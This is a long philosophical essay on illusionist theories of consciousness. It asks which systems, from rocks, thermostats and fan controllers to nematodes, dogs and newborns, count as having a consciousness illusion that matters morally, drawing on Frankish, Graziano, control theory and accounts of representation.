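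The best support for the label on Frankish is the idea of a quasi-phenomenal property, which introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. In a footnote to the 2016 paper, Frankish credits Pereboom with noticing that an illusionist could redefine a phenomenal property as either the neural property that *normally* causes the misrepresentation or the property of being a neural state that *could* cause it. The second definition leads to the added-introspection reading. The first is safer, because one can find out which property normally causes the misrepresentation in people and then look for it in other animals, whether or not they introspect. But Frankish also says in the same paper that an inner life like ours consists in a kind of introspective self-awareness that creates the illusion, which requires the illusion to occur.

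The 2024 paper is clearer and doesn't really fit any of the three readings. In it, Frankish locates consciousness in the first-order processes that introspection monitors, and he holds that pain is bad even without the illusion. When a reflective creature in pain believes that it is in a bad state, the belief is justified because it is reliably connected with whatever makes the state bad. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with a critic named Clark, Frankish also denies that he is committed to the view that the illusion is what picks out experiences. According to PRISM's *Keith Frankish*, a summary of a podcast conversation, he thinks moral concern should track a creature's interests and its investment in its own continued existence, whatever it reports about its inner life. At most, he uses possible illusions to say which states are conscious, and he gives a different explanation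 of why those states matter.

Dung (2022), in *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, develops the "normally" version for animals. Dung suggests that it might be enough for an animal to be in the types of emotional, motivational and perceptual states that introspecting beings misrepresent as phenomenal. One of Dung's arguments comes from Muehlhauser. When my foot hurts, I judge roughly that "whatever this is, this is really bad". If "this" turns out to be a functional state, the judgment was about a functional state all along, and it applies to any creature in the same state. Dung allows that a quasi-phenomenal state with no valence may have no value, and admits that the role of introspection needs more examination.

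Graziano describes a chain of four items: a real process in the brain, an automatic model of that process, the higher cognition that the model informs, and speech. The added-introspection reading would require only the real process, and Graziano clearly thinks that isn't enough. His example is the brain's complicated pattern of blood flow, which neurons could in principle detect and model. People could have evolved the ability to introspect on it, but apparently they didn't, and nobody claims to be aware of it. It is harder to say whether the model would be enough without higher cognition. His thought experiment about plugging a speech engine into a machine's self-model suggests the added-belief reading, but in the 2024 paper he calls the question of which items are necessary "poorly formulated" and compares it to asking which part of a car contains its "drive-around essence". That answer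 is reasonable if the goal is to explain what people say, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide how to treat an animal that has the model and lacks the higher cognition.

In Humphrey's theory, as Frankish summarizes it, a creature's evaluative responses to stimuli interact with incoming sensory signals to form complex feedback loops. When the creature monitors these loops, they seem to have otherworldly properties. This "magic show" gives the creature a new interest in its own existence and leads it to engage more deeply with its surroundings. An illusion must occur to have these effects, so of the three readings, the actual-belief reading comes closest to fitting the theory. But on this account only humans come to believe in an ego or soul, and other animals may have something looser than a belief.

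### What an added module can do

Humphrey compares consciousness to the Gregundrum, an ungainly object that looks like a solid Penrose triangle from exactly one angle. A Penrose triangle is a figure that people can draw but not build. The Gregundrum's ability to create this illusion is real and unusual, and it has that ability even when nobody is standing in the right place. But if viewers may wear any headset, including one that shows a Penrose triangle whatever is in front of it, then every object can create the illusion. The two readings that allow added processes therefore need a rule about which headsets to allow, and a good one is hard to find. The illustration below shows the difficulty but doesn't prove that no good rule exists.

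Let *s* be the state of a system and *M* a module that somebody connects to it. The module outputs either *B*, the belief that something matters, or nothing. If any module is allowed, we can choose one that ignores its input:

$$M(s) = B \text{ for every } s.$$

Connecting this module to a rock produces the belief, so the rock qualifies, and so does everything else.

We could require the output to depend on the system's state, so that at least one state produces *B* and at least one does not, but nearly every module would pass. A system with *n* distinguishable states allows $2^n$ different modules, because each state can lead to *B* or to nothing. Only two of them ignore the state, the one that always outputs *B* and the one that never does. That leaves $2^n - 2$, which is 1,022 out of 1,024 for a system with ten states. Even a thermostat passes with the one-line rule "if the room is too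 cold, output *B*", and a rock that can be warm or cold passes with a similar rule. For a thermostat with two states, two of the four modules pass. One produces the belief when the room is cold and the other when it is warm, so we can't say which condition matters to the thermostat.

The illusionist in the discussion suggested that the system's own responses might break such ties. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold, so a module that treats cold as bad fits its behavior better than one that treats cold as good. This is an improvement, and it may exclude the rock, whose temperature only drifts toward that of its surroundings, but the thermostat still passes.

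Another remedy is to fix the module in advance, for instance as human-like introspection together with human-like belief formation. We would then have to decide where to connect the thermostat to it. The same thermostat signal will produce a belief that something hurts if it arrives where pain signals normally do, and a belief about a color if it arrives where color signals normally do. Human introspection probably also needs a rich pattern of activity across many neurons, and the thermostat supplies one bit, so a converter would have to supply the rest. We could ban converters, but then the module would work only with systems that encode information as human brains do, and an octopus might fail just because its brain encodes information differently.

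The problem is milder for the dog. Dogs and people inherited much of their pain system from a common ancestor, so anatomy suggests which connections correspond. The added-introspection reading therefore gives a fairly definite answer for mammals, which were already the least doubtful cases. For insects and machines, the answer depends mostly on the module designer's choices.

The "normally" version needs no module, but it requires a standard for how similar an animal's state must be to the human one. *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a blog post about phenomenal consciousness in animals, raises the same difficulty for people who look for something like the human brain's system for broadcasting information. Declaring that a certain degree of resemblance is enough "would be a stipulation, not a discovery". An illusionist who looks for quasi-phenomenal properties in a bee has the same problem.

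The added-belief reading is a little harder to trivialize, because the system must supply its own self-model and most rocks presumably have none. But the faulty memory alert arguably has one, and a one-line module could turn "memory use is above 90%" into "this is bad". The natural fix is to let the module turn something into a belief only if the self-model already represents it. But if the self-model already represents something as bad, the system has most of what the actual-belief reading requires, and the only remaining question is whether that representation amounts to a belief.

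### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers have had a similar argument about computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves among a fixed set of states according to rules. For example, an automaton might go through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, so its states in four successive minutes can be labelled $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$. If A is defined as "$r_1$ or $r_3$" and B as "$r_2$ or $r_4$", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. With other definitions, it would go through any other sequence, including one that represents a brain in pain. John Searle argued that a wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of the word processor WordStar.

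David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system that goes through the right sequence of states implements a program only if it would also have done what the program requires from a different state or with a different input. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did. Chalmers conceded that his condition about other states and inputs is too weak on its own for simple automata without inputs, which any object with something like a clock and a dial inside it can implement. He therefore also required the parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the object, which must interact in the right way.

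The requirement about what would have happened rules out the module that always outputs *B*. It doesn't rule out the thermostat, because the module would have output nothing if the room had been warm. The requirement about parts is more useful, since a thermostat has almost no parts that could correspond to those of a mind that forms beliefs. But a system can meet this requirement only if it already contains most of the relevant structure, and the module adds less as the system contains more of that structure.

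The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in a 2011 essay looking at how much of the computation the interpreter does. Suppose someone claims that a waterfall plays chess, and offers a program that converts the water's motion into moves. If a program of about the same size and speed could play equally well without access to the waterfall, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess.

This test needs some adjustment before it can apply to modules. A module can output "this is bad" with very little computation and no input, so even a human brain would seem to contribute nothing. We should set a harder task, such as identifying what is bad, how bad it is and what would relieve it, across thousands of different situations. With access to a person's brain, a module might do this with modest computation, but without access it would have to simulate much of the brain. Access to a thermostat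 saves the module one temperature reading. This is probably the best fix available, although its answer is a matter of degree instead of a yes or no, and a nematode would fall somewhere in the middle.

Aaronson has also described a case that is a problem for this repair. Cryptographers know how to run computations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose a computer simulates a person's brain in this way, and the only key is in another galaxy. A module could easily read the simulation if it included the key, but would have practically no chance otherwise. So whether the simulation passes depends on whether we count the key as part of the module, even though the computer does the same thing either way.

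### If only actual events matter

Counterfactual robustness, which Chalmers required, means being set up to respond correctly even in situations that don't occur. Some people see no moral importance in it. Suppose engineers record when every neuron in a brain fires during a minute of severe pain, then build a device that makes the same neurons fire again at the same moments. The device would ignore any change in the brain's inputs, so the replay isn't robust. But every firing happens again, and it is hard to see why parts that did nothing during the first minute should determine whether the second is bad. The illusionist in the online discussion was more than 90% confident of not caring about robustness at all.

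An example from Aaronson supports the same conclusion. He describes an enormous table that lists a person's response to every possible sequence of stimuli, and that nobody ever consults. Nothing is happening in the table, but if facts about what the person would do were enough, it could still matter.

Both readings that allow added processes are claims about what would happen after a change, so anyone who cares only about actual events has a reason to reject them. A defender could reply that sugar in a dry packet is soluble because of how its molecules are arranged now, and water only reveals this. That is fair, but then the present arrangement is what matters, and the defender should be able to describe it without mentioning the module.

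On the actual-belief reading, if robustness doesn't matter, even randomly moving particles might count as having the illusion, because they could by chance go through the same steps as a process that forms beliefs. The illusionist in the discussion therefore gave relatively little weight to views on which nematodes matter and random particles don't, but wondered whether this inference was overconfident.

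Someone who stops requiring robustness can probably still ignore dust, as long as they have a strict rule for matching particles to neurons. Suppose each of a nematode's 302 neurons is simply on or off at each of ten moments, and each particle also switches on and off at random. If any particle may stand in for any neuron, each neuron only needs a particle with the right ten-step pattern. About one particle in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ has it, so a speck of dust contains plenty of complete matches. But if we fix the layout beforehand, so that only a particle in one particular position can stand in for a given neuron, all 3,020 values must be right together. The chance of that is one in $2^{3020}$, or roughly one in $10^{909}$, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A strict rule would not rule out dust under a very undemanding account of belief. If 20 on-off values in a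 fixed layout were enough, the chance would be about one in a million and matches would be common.

### What requiring an actual belief would cost

The actual-belief reading avoids the module problem and also explains why nobody worries much about pain signals in an anaesthetised patient's brain. If that brain were connected to the right introspective and belief-forming processes, it would believe that something is terribly wrong. This would take no engineering, because the patient already has these processes and only needs to wake up. The added-introspection reading therefore seems to count the operation as bad for the patient in much the same way as an operation without anaesthetic. A defender could answer that anaesthetics also suppress the reactions that introspection would normally detect, but this won't be equally true of every drug and dose.

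The main problem with the actual-belief reading is that it may exclude newborn babies and many animals. Dung considers a skeptic who holds that quasi-phenomenal states require introspection, so only quite sophisticated animals can have them. On that view, an animal might be frantic to escape something and unable to attend to anything else, and still have no quasi-phenomenal states. Frankish remarks that only a philosopher could seriously doubt that an injured, whimpering dog is in pain. The dog may well have a simple belief that something is wrong, but it is harder to be confident that a baby a few hours old has one.

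One could reply that the choice of module and connections isn't arbitrary for a baby, because normal development will supply both. But this reply doesn't apply to an adult animal that will never develop them, and it seems to give the wrong reason for sparing the baby pain. People give a newborn anaesthetic because the operation would hurt now, and they would do the same for one who wouldn't live long enough to form beliefs.

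Even adults don't always have an active belief that something matters. Someone in dreamless sleep may have none, and few people think that sleepers stop being moral patients. We could say that a system counts if it *tends* to generate the belief. This brings back the idea of a possible illusion, but in a much more limited form, because the system must be able to produce the belief with the equipment it already has.

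The other participant in the online discussion objected that it is odd for an animal's whole moral status to depend on a model of attention, which probably needs little computing power compared with everything else a brain does. The participant compared this to saying that a working cuckoo clock is unimportant until somebody draws a diagram of how its parts fit together. The parts of our brains that produce verbal thoughts can detect only some of our inner processes, and the participant suspected that we are biased towards caring about those, much as people care more about suffering that is nearby.

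A small part can have large effects, so size isn't a decisive objection. If Humphrey is right, the illusion changes how a creature engages with the whole world. To separate the belief from its effects, suppose a vet has a drug that blocks only the last step, in which the dog comes to believe that something is wrong. The dog still whimpers, its heart still races, and it still struggles to get away. On the actual-belief reading, the vet could use this drug and set the dog's leg without any other anaesthetic, which I suspect would horrify most people.

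Someone who shares that reaction but wants to keep the actual-belief reading could lower the standard for what counts as a belief. If the dog's struggling already involves a crude belief that this must stop, the drug can't remove the belief without also stopping the struggle. A lower standard would also count newborns as having beliefs, but if it is low enough, it will count the memory alert too.

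## When an internal state counts as a model

The inventor of the memory alert felt that simplified models, some of them persistently wrong, are everywhere. If so, trivial cases will keep turning up however carefully anyone defines a consciousness illusion. A well-known theorem about control systems seems to support this view, but it proves much less than its title suggests. The title says that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which would seem to mean that anything that keeps itself in working order needs a model of itself.

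### The good regulator theorem

A regulator responds to disturbances so as to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that designers of regulators have no choice about making models. They considered a system with possible states *S*, a regulator with possible responses *R*, and outcomes *Z* that depend on both. They measured the regulator's success by the entropy of the outcomes,

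$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log_2 p(z),$$

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more varied. The theorem is that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy is a function from *S* to *R*. In other words, it has exactly one response to each state of the system.

One example is a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956). One player picks a disturbance, then the other, the regulator, sees it and picks a response. A table gives the outcome for each pair of choices.

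| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose the three disturbances are equally likely. A regulator that always responds with α gets each outcome a third of the time, so the entropy is about 1.58 bits. A better one responds to 2 with α and to 3 with γ, but tosses a coin between α and β when the disturbance is 1. It gets *a* five times out of six and *b* otherwise, which lowers the entropy to 0.65 bits. If it always responds to 1 with β, the outcome is always *a* and the entropy is zero. The best regulator is therefore the function 1→β, 2→α, 3→γ, and "model" in the theorem means only this function.

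The general proof works in the same way. If a regulator's different responses to the same disturbance lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. If the responses lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random does not raise the entropy. Conant and Ashby conceded that such a regulator could be optimal without being a model, but dismissed it as unnecessarily complex.

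A function can be a very poor model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a function may give the same response to every disturbance. If every entry in the α column of the table were *a*, a lever stuck at α would be an optimal regulator, but we could learn nothing about the disturbance from its position. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, raises the opposite problem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so a regulator that copied its input to its output would also count as a model.

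Conant and Ashby acknowledged that they found no natural boundary between models and other things. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, then a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, then a subway map. They also remarked that it might seem possible to adjust the definitions to make almost any claim true, including the title of their paper.

### A fan, a bacterium and a clock

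Suppose a processor controls its own fan, and its temperature is steadiest when the fan is off at idle, slow under a moderate load and fast under a heavy one. The fan's speed is then a function of the workload, so it is a "model" of the workload in Conant and Ashby's sense. We could call this a self-model, since the fan and the workload belong to the same computer. But we could equally say that the regulator is only the circuit that drives the fan, so the processor is outside it and the circuit has no model of itself. The theorem applies either way and doesn't specify where the regulator ends.

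The gut bacterium *E. coli* finds food by detecting whether the concentration of food molecules is rising as it swims. When these molecules bind to its receptors, the receptors become less active. Enzymes then slowly attach small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which brings their activity back to its usual level. The receptors end up with more tags where there is more food, so the tags work as a short-term memory of how much food there was.

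Biologists have explained this kind of adaptation with a relative of the theorem, the internal model principle. People often state it as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment, though *The Internal Model Principle* notes that every word of that claim needs clarification. To cancel out a lasting change in the food supply completely, the bacterium needs something that can build up to a new level and stay there, and the tags can do that. They resemble the environment only in this respect. They also track the food outside, even though they sit on the bacterium's own receptors. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth observes that biologists describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and making decisions, but the theories they use for it are simple dynamical ones.

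A more general definition comes from Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*. Roughly, a system *M* models a system *X* if there is a map *μ* from the states of *X* onto the states of *M* that continues to hold as both systems change:

$$\mu(\text{next state of } X) = \text{next state of } \mu(X).$$

Suppose a computer's case contains a battery-powered clock that isn't connected to the circuits. Let *X* be the computer and clock together, and let *μ* ignore everything except the clock. The equation holds, so the clock is a model of the whole machine that contains it. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues call a model trivial when it is independent of the rest of the system in this way, because we can't learn anything about the rest from its state. If this counts as a self-model, nearly everything contains one, but that is no more worrying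 than nearly everything having parts.

### Beliefs in a governor and a thermostat

Perhaps a better test is whether a system has something like beliefs. The standard example in this debate is the centrifugal governor. According to *When does a control system compute?* (2026), millers used it in the 17th century to adjust the gap between their millstones when high winds might turn the upper stone too fast, and James Watt later adapted it for steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

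In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can control something well without representing it. A computer doing the same job would measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction, but the governor takes none of these steps. Others reply that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist this reply mostly because the governor's parts work by pushing and pulling on one another.

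Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, showed how easy it is to describe the governor as an agent with beliefs. They used active inference, a theory on which brains act and perceive so as to reduce errors in their predictions. Let *θ* be the angle of the arms and *θ*₀ the angle at which the engine runs steadily. They gave the governor these assumptions about the engine:

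$$\theta = x + z, \qquad x' = -\alpha(x - \theta_0) + w.$$

The governor "observes" *θ*, which reflects a hidden state *x* of the engine plus some measurement noise *z*. It "expects" *x* to return to *θ*₀ at a rate *α*, apart from random fluctuations *w*. If *α* is very large, the governor's estimate of *x* settles at *θ*₀ almost immediately, and all it can do about a prediction error is act. With suitable constants, its action *a* changes at the rate

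$$\dot{a} = -\frac{k}{I}\sin(\theta_0)\,(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where *k* relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque and *I* is the flywheel's moment of inertia. This is the textbook equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium. The match is exact partly because Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg chose the constants to produce it.

They consider it a "category mistake" to look for these assumptions inside the governor. No part of the governor corresponds to the noise *z* or the rate *α*, which belong to the scientist's description. They also mention that the roles could be reversed, so that the engine is an agent controlling what it observes of the governor. They draw a comparison with Coulomb's law, which gives the force between two electrons. We can use the law to predict how an electron will move without supposing that the electron calculates anything.

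*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that this sort of description applies to every good regulator. For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater off when the room reaches 21 degrees and on when it falls to 19. Once this cycle starts, only four combinations occur: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21.

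These beliefs also change sensibly. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20, and then ran the heater for a minute, would expect 20 or 21. If the sensor reports 21, the thermostat switches to "off", which stands for 20 or 21. That is less precise than the sensor's report but consistent with it, and the definition allows a system to forget details. In general, let *K* be a set of combinations (*x*, *y*) of the regulator's state and the environment's state, such that the pair never leaves *K* once it is in it. The belief that goes with state *x* is

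$$B(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in K\,\}.$$

The theorem is that a regulator can keep things within the desired bounds indefinitely if and only if an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that change consistently and always imply that its goal is met.

A doorstop also qualifies. It has only one state, so it has only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this but call the interpretation trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who eliminates suspects one at a time. They think many systems of interest lie between these extremes, but they don't offer a measure of how trivial a given system's beliefs are.

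Their theorem gives limited support to the idea that self-models are everywhere. It covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that controls its own body temperature, but the model it attributes to them is of their environment. So if the whole computer is the regulator, the theorem attributes to it beliefs about the room, not about the computer. It attributes beliefs about the processor only if we treat the fan circuit as the regulator and the processor as its environment, and then the fan circuit's beliefs are not about itself.

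Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs belong to both the system and the observer's description of it. The observer chooses where the system ends, what its goal is and how it achieves the goal. But the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, and many interpretations would fail.

This is a sensible position for a theory of control, but awkward for anyone who wants moral status to depend on such beliefs. If two observers can correctly interpret the same worm in different ways, and only one of them finds a belief that something is wrong, we can't make the worm a moral patient by choosing that observer. We would need a reason to prefer one interpretation. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) suggests that we are justified in saying a system *has* a model if this leads to testable predictions we wouldn't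 otherwise have made. The governor fails this test, since van Gelder's mechanical description already predicts everything it does.

### Stricter accounts of representation

Illusionists have another reason to want a stricter criterion for models. An illusion is a kind of error, so a state that can't be wrong can't be an illusion. If Ashby's regulator starts to respond to disturbance 1 with γ, it will regulate badly, but it will be following a different function rather than making a mistake about disturbance 1. A theorem about functions therefore can't show that simple systems are full of illusions, even if it shows that they contain many "models".

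The philosopher William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), argues that a state is a representation only if it performs its function by representing something. Many supposed representations are just links in a causal chain. For example, pulling a gun's trigger reliably moves the firing pin, which fires the gun, but saying that the pin represents the trigger to the rest of the gun adds nothing to this explanation. A map is different because a traveler who uses it succeeds only if its layout matches that of the land.

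Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is more permissive. In his view, a system represents something if it has the function of producing an outcome and does so by using a relation between its internal states and the world. The relation may be a correlation or a match in structure, and the function may come from natural selection, learning or design. A state misrepresents when the relation does not hold and this explains why the system fails to produce the outcome.

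Many philosophers add that a system should be able to use a model when the thing it models is absent, as we do when we plan a route at home, and that the model must be able to be wrong. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* shows when a regulator would need such a model. The regulator receives information at one time and acts on it later, has to store as little information as possible, and learns which of many tasks it faces only when it has to act. An optimal regulator must then store the equivalent of a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states, and nothing more. In a version of Ashby's game with these conditions, the regulator would see the disturbance, lose sight of it, and only then learn whether to produce *a*, *b* or *c*, so it would have to remember which disturbance it saw.

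These accounts give different answers for a thermostat, a fan controller and the brain's map of the body.

| Requirement | Thermostat | Fan controller | Body map |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function from the system's states | Met | Met | Met |
| Ramsey: works by representing | Not met | Met only if it simulates the chip | Met where the brain uses it to plan |
| Shea: exploits a useful relation | Probably met | Met | Met |
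| Usable alone and capable of error | Error only | Met only if it simulates the chip | Met |

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. Ramsey would treat the strip like the firing pin. On Shea's account, it matters that designers chose the strip because its bend depends on the temperature, and that this dependence explains why the thermostat usually works and why the room stays cold when a nearby lamp warms the strip. Even if the strip represents something, it represents the room, so it is not a self-model.

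A fan controller that turns a temperature reading directly into a fan speed is much like the thermostat, except that it measures part of the machine it belongs to. A slightly more complex controller can predict temperatures before it acts. Suppose the chip is at 60 degrees, each new job will add 8 degrees and each step of fan speed will remove 3. Before starting two jobs, the controller calculates that the chip would reach 76 degrees with the fan off, 73 at the first step and 70 at the second, so it sets the fan to the second step to stay within a limit of 70. It has used a model of its own machine to compare situations that haven't occurred. The model works because it matches how the chip heats up, but it can be wrong. If dust has clogged the fan so that each step removes only 2 degrees, the chip will reach 72.

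The brain's map of the body can do the same sort of thing on a much larger scale. People can plan or imagine a reach without moving, and many amputees still feel the missing limb, so the map can persist without the body part it represents and can be wrong about it. Neighboring patches of the brain's surface respond to touch on neighboring patches of skin, but this layout represents the body only if the brain uses the match. Otherwise, it could just be a convenient way to arrange the wiring.

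So the claim that almost every information-processing system contains a simple self-model is too strong. Thermostats and pocket calculators have none on any of the stricter accounts of representation. But self-models are still common, since any program that plans how to use its own memory, battery or cooling is likely to have one, and the model can be a single line of arithmetic. The stricter accounts exclude doorstops and stray clocks, but they don't exclude a predictive fan controller. Excluding that controller would require an objection to what its model depicts.

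### Whether a response can be a model of itself

The illusionist in the online discussion thought that nematodes might not matter because they don't model their own responses. A worm recoils from a harmful chemical, but perhaps nothing in the worm represents the recoil. The illusionist then objected to their own argument, saying that the recoil might already be a model of itself. Such a model would certainly be accurate, and it would need no extra neurons.

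Some of the definitions above do allow this. If *μ* maps every state of a system to itself, the equation for a model holds automatically, so everything is a model of itself. The illusionist called this a degenerate case, because a belief is not normally about itself unless it explicitly refers to itself, as in "this belief is true", and a recoil doesn't do that. Illusionism also provides a stronger reply. If a recoil represents only itself, just by being what it is, it can never be wrong, so it can't be an illusion and doesn't help someone who thinks that illusions are what matter.

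A harder version of the objection uses two states instead of one. A worm's nerve cell fires and a muscle contracts, so perhaps the contraction is a model of the firing. The muscle can twitch without a signal, so such a model could at least be wrong. But the contraction's job is to move the worm. Unless something else in the worm uses the contraction as information about what the nerve did, the contraction is only the next step in a causal chain, like the firing pin.

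Many animals have cells that use information about their own responses in this way. When an animal moves, its brain often sends a copy of the command to its sensory areas, which use it to cancel out the sensations that the movement will cause. The copy stands for the response, has a use of its own, and misleads the animal if something blocks the movement, so it meets Shea's requirement. Perhaps it also meets Ramsey's where the brain uses it to predict how the movement will unfold. A very small nervous system could contain such a copy, so the illusionist can't assume that simple animals have no models of their responses. But a copy of the command "turn left" represents only a turn to the left, not whether turning is good or bad.

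## What a self-model must say to be a consciousness illusion

A predictive fan controller has a model of its own machine, but the model represents only temperatures and fan speeds. If it isn't a consciousness illusion, that is presumably because it represents the wrong things. Illusionists disagree about what a self-model must represent to count as a consciousness illusion, but representing the system's own attention, the obvious candidate, is not enough.

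### The eel machine and the essence machine

When someone looks at an apple on a crowded table, the brain's signals for the apple compete with its signals for everything else. If the apple's signals win, they have more influence on memory and behavior. This process is attention. *The attention schema theory* (Webb and Graziano, 2015) points out that attention lets the brain process the apple's shape and color accurately but gives it no basis for concluding that it is aware of them. The brain needs information about its own attention to reach that conclusion.

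According to the theory, the brain has this information because it models its attention in order to control it, much as it models the body in order to control the limbs. The body model includes the arm's position but not its blood vessels. The model of attention, or attention schema, similarly leaves out neurons and the competition between signals. It represents attention as something inside the person, with no moving parts, that takes hold of the apple and makes it vivid. When people use this model to describe themselves, they say that they have subjective experience.

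The main evidence is that attention and reported awareness nearly always go together. A driver who says they were not conscious of a road sign almost certainly paid it no attention, and experimenters find it hard to separate attention from awareness. This supports a close link between them, but we would expect the same correlation if attention produced real phenomenal consciousness.

Suppose a system has a consciousness illusion if it models its own attention. A programmer can build such a network in a few lines of code, and people often ask Graziano whether it would be conscious. In *What makes us so certain that we're conscious?*, Graziano (2020) answers that it would not, and imagines three machines to explain why. Each is connected to a perfect speech engine, which translates any information it receives into English.

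The first machine's model contains only the place where attention is pointing, so the speech engine produces a list of locations. The second machine's model is much more detailed, but it depicts attention as a moray eel darting around the world, perhaps because the machine already had a use for depictions of eels. This machine claims that there is an eel nearby. The third machine has no attention, but its self-model depicts a subtle, powerful, nonphysical essence with every property that people attribute to consciousness, and this machine claims to be conscious.

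So modeling attention is neither sufficient nor necessary for the illusion. The illusion depends on what the model depicts, whatever it is a model of. Graziano considers this a logical certainty, since people can believe or claim only what the information in their brains represents. The hypothesis that the illusion comes from a model of attention in humans and other animals is separate, and evidence could overturn it.

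The speech engine makes the third case look easier than it is. It can translate the machine's information faithfully only if that information already has a meaning. The first machine's information does, because its codes correspond to places. But the third machine contains neither an essence nor attention for its model to correspond to. Graziano just stipulates that the model depicts an essence. On Shea's account, the machine would have to use some relation between the model and the world, and it is hard to see what that relation would be.

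The smallest essence machine also looks rather unimpressive. A programmer could give a robot vacuum cleaner a record that describes a component as weightless, without parts, and able to take hold of objects and guide the robot's choices. A speech engine that interprets this record generously might turn it into a claim to have a soul. Graziano would presumably reply that the record lacks most of the properties people attribute to consciousness. He would be right, but a model can depict more or fewer of these properties, and his reply doesn't settle how many are enough.

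### Six subjects for the same caricature

Graziano's 2024 paper separates what a model depicts from what it is a model *of* by considering six theories about a man called Bob, who says he has a subjective experience of an apple. All six assume that Bob says this because of a model in his brain. They differ over what the model represents:

1. **A real, nonphysical experience.** Bob's neurons would need some way of detecting the experience, as cells in the retina detect light, or it could not affect what he says. Graziano thinks this is very unlikely.
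2. **Nothing.** Bob might have picked up the model from his culture, in which case only humans would have the illusion. Graziano doubts that evolution would produce a brain that spends energy on modeling something that doesn't exist, or that nearly every culture would share the mistake.
3. **The integration of information in his brain.** It is unclear whether neurons can detect this, or what use a model of it would be.
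4. **The global workspace**, the brain's system for broadcasting selected information. A model of it would be useful because what enters the workspace largely determines behavior.
5. **Attention**, as in attention schema theory.
6. **Deep, selective processing in the brain**, of which integration, the workspace and attention are partial descriptions. Graziano offers this as a way to combine the previous three.

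Bob says the same thing under all six theories. For someone who thinks the illusion itself is what matters morally, the choice of theory doesn't affect whether Bob counts, but it greatly affects where we should look for other cases. On the second theory, only animals with something like human culture could have the illusion, whereas on the fifth, any animal that needs to control its attention is a candidate.

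Requiring a self-model also rules out some trivial cases. Nearly everything integrates information to some degree, so integrated information theory may imply that nearly everything is conscious. In the illusionist version, a system also needs a model that represents this integration as experience, and very few systems are likely to have one.

Graziano suggests that "caricature" may be a better word than "illusion", because a caricature distorts something real. But a caricature can invent features or leave out real ones, and illusionists disagree about which happens in introspection.

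### Wrong or merely incomplete

In *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, Kammerer calls an illusion **rich** if a process that thinking cannot influence produces an incorrect representation, as with the Müller-Lyer lines. "Rich" here does not mean detailed. An illusion is **sparse** if the representation is only incomplete and the person draws a false conclusion from it.

Kammerer's example of a sparse illusion is an old stage trick. A woman stands against a dark background with a black cloth over her head, and the spectators conclude that she has no head. What they see is accurate, since her head is hidden from view. Their mistake is to infer that she has no head because they don't see one, and someone who knows the trick can avoid this inference.

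Kammerer classifies his own theory and Pereboom's as rich. He interprets Dennett's as sparse, because Dennett compares introspection to computer icons, which mislead only people who think the computer contains simple objects just like them. He also classifies Graziano's theory as sparse, and says that Graziano confirmed this in conversation. Graziano's own comparison is with white light, which people naturally assume is pure because vision doesn't show that it is a mixture of colors.

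This fits awkwardly with the essence machine, whose self-model positively depicts something nonphysical. If the human attention schema is sparse, it leaves out the physical details of attention but never depicts attention as nonphysical. The conclusion that there are no physical details then comes from higher thought.

Incompleteness alone is too weak a condition, since every model leaves something out. Requiring a false conclusion as well excludes the memory alert, which draws no conclusions, but a small program can still qualify. Many databases treat anything they have no record of as false. For example, if a flight database lists no flight at noon, a query for one returns "no". Suppose an inventory program follows this rule and has an entry for its own processor with nothing under "parts". A query about whether the processor has parts then returns "no". The program has made the spectators'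 mistake about itself, and filling in the entry can correct it.

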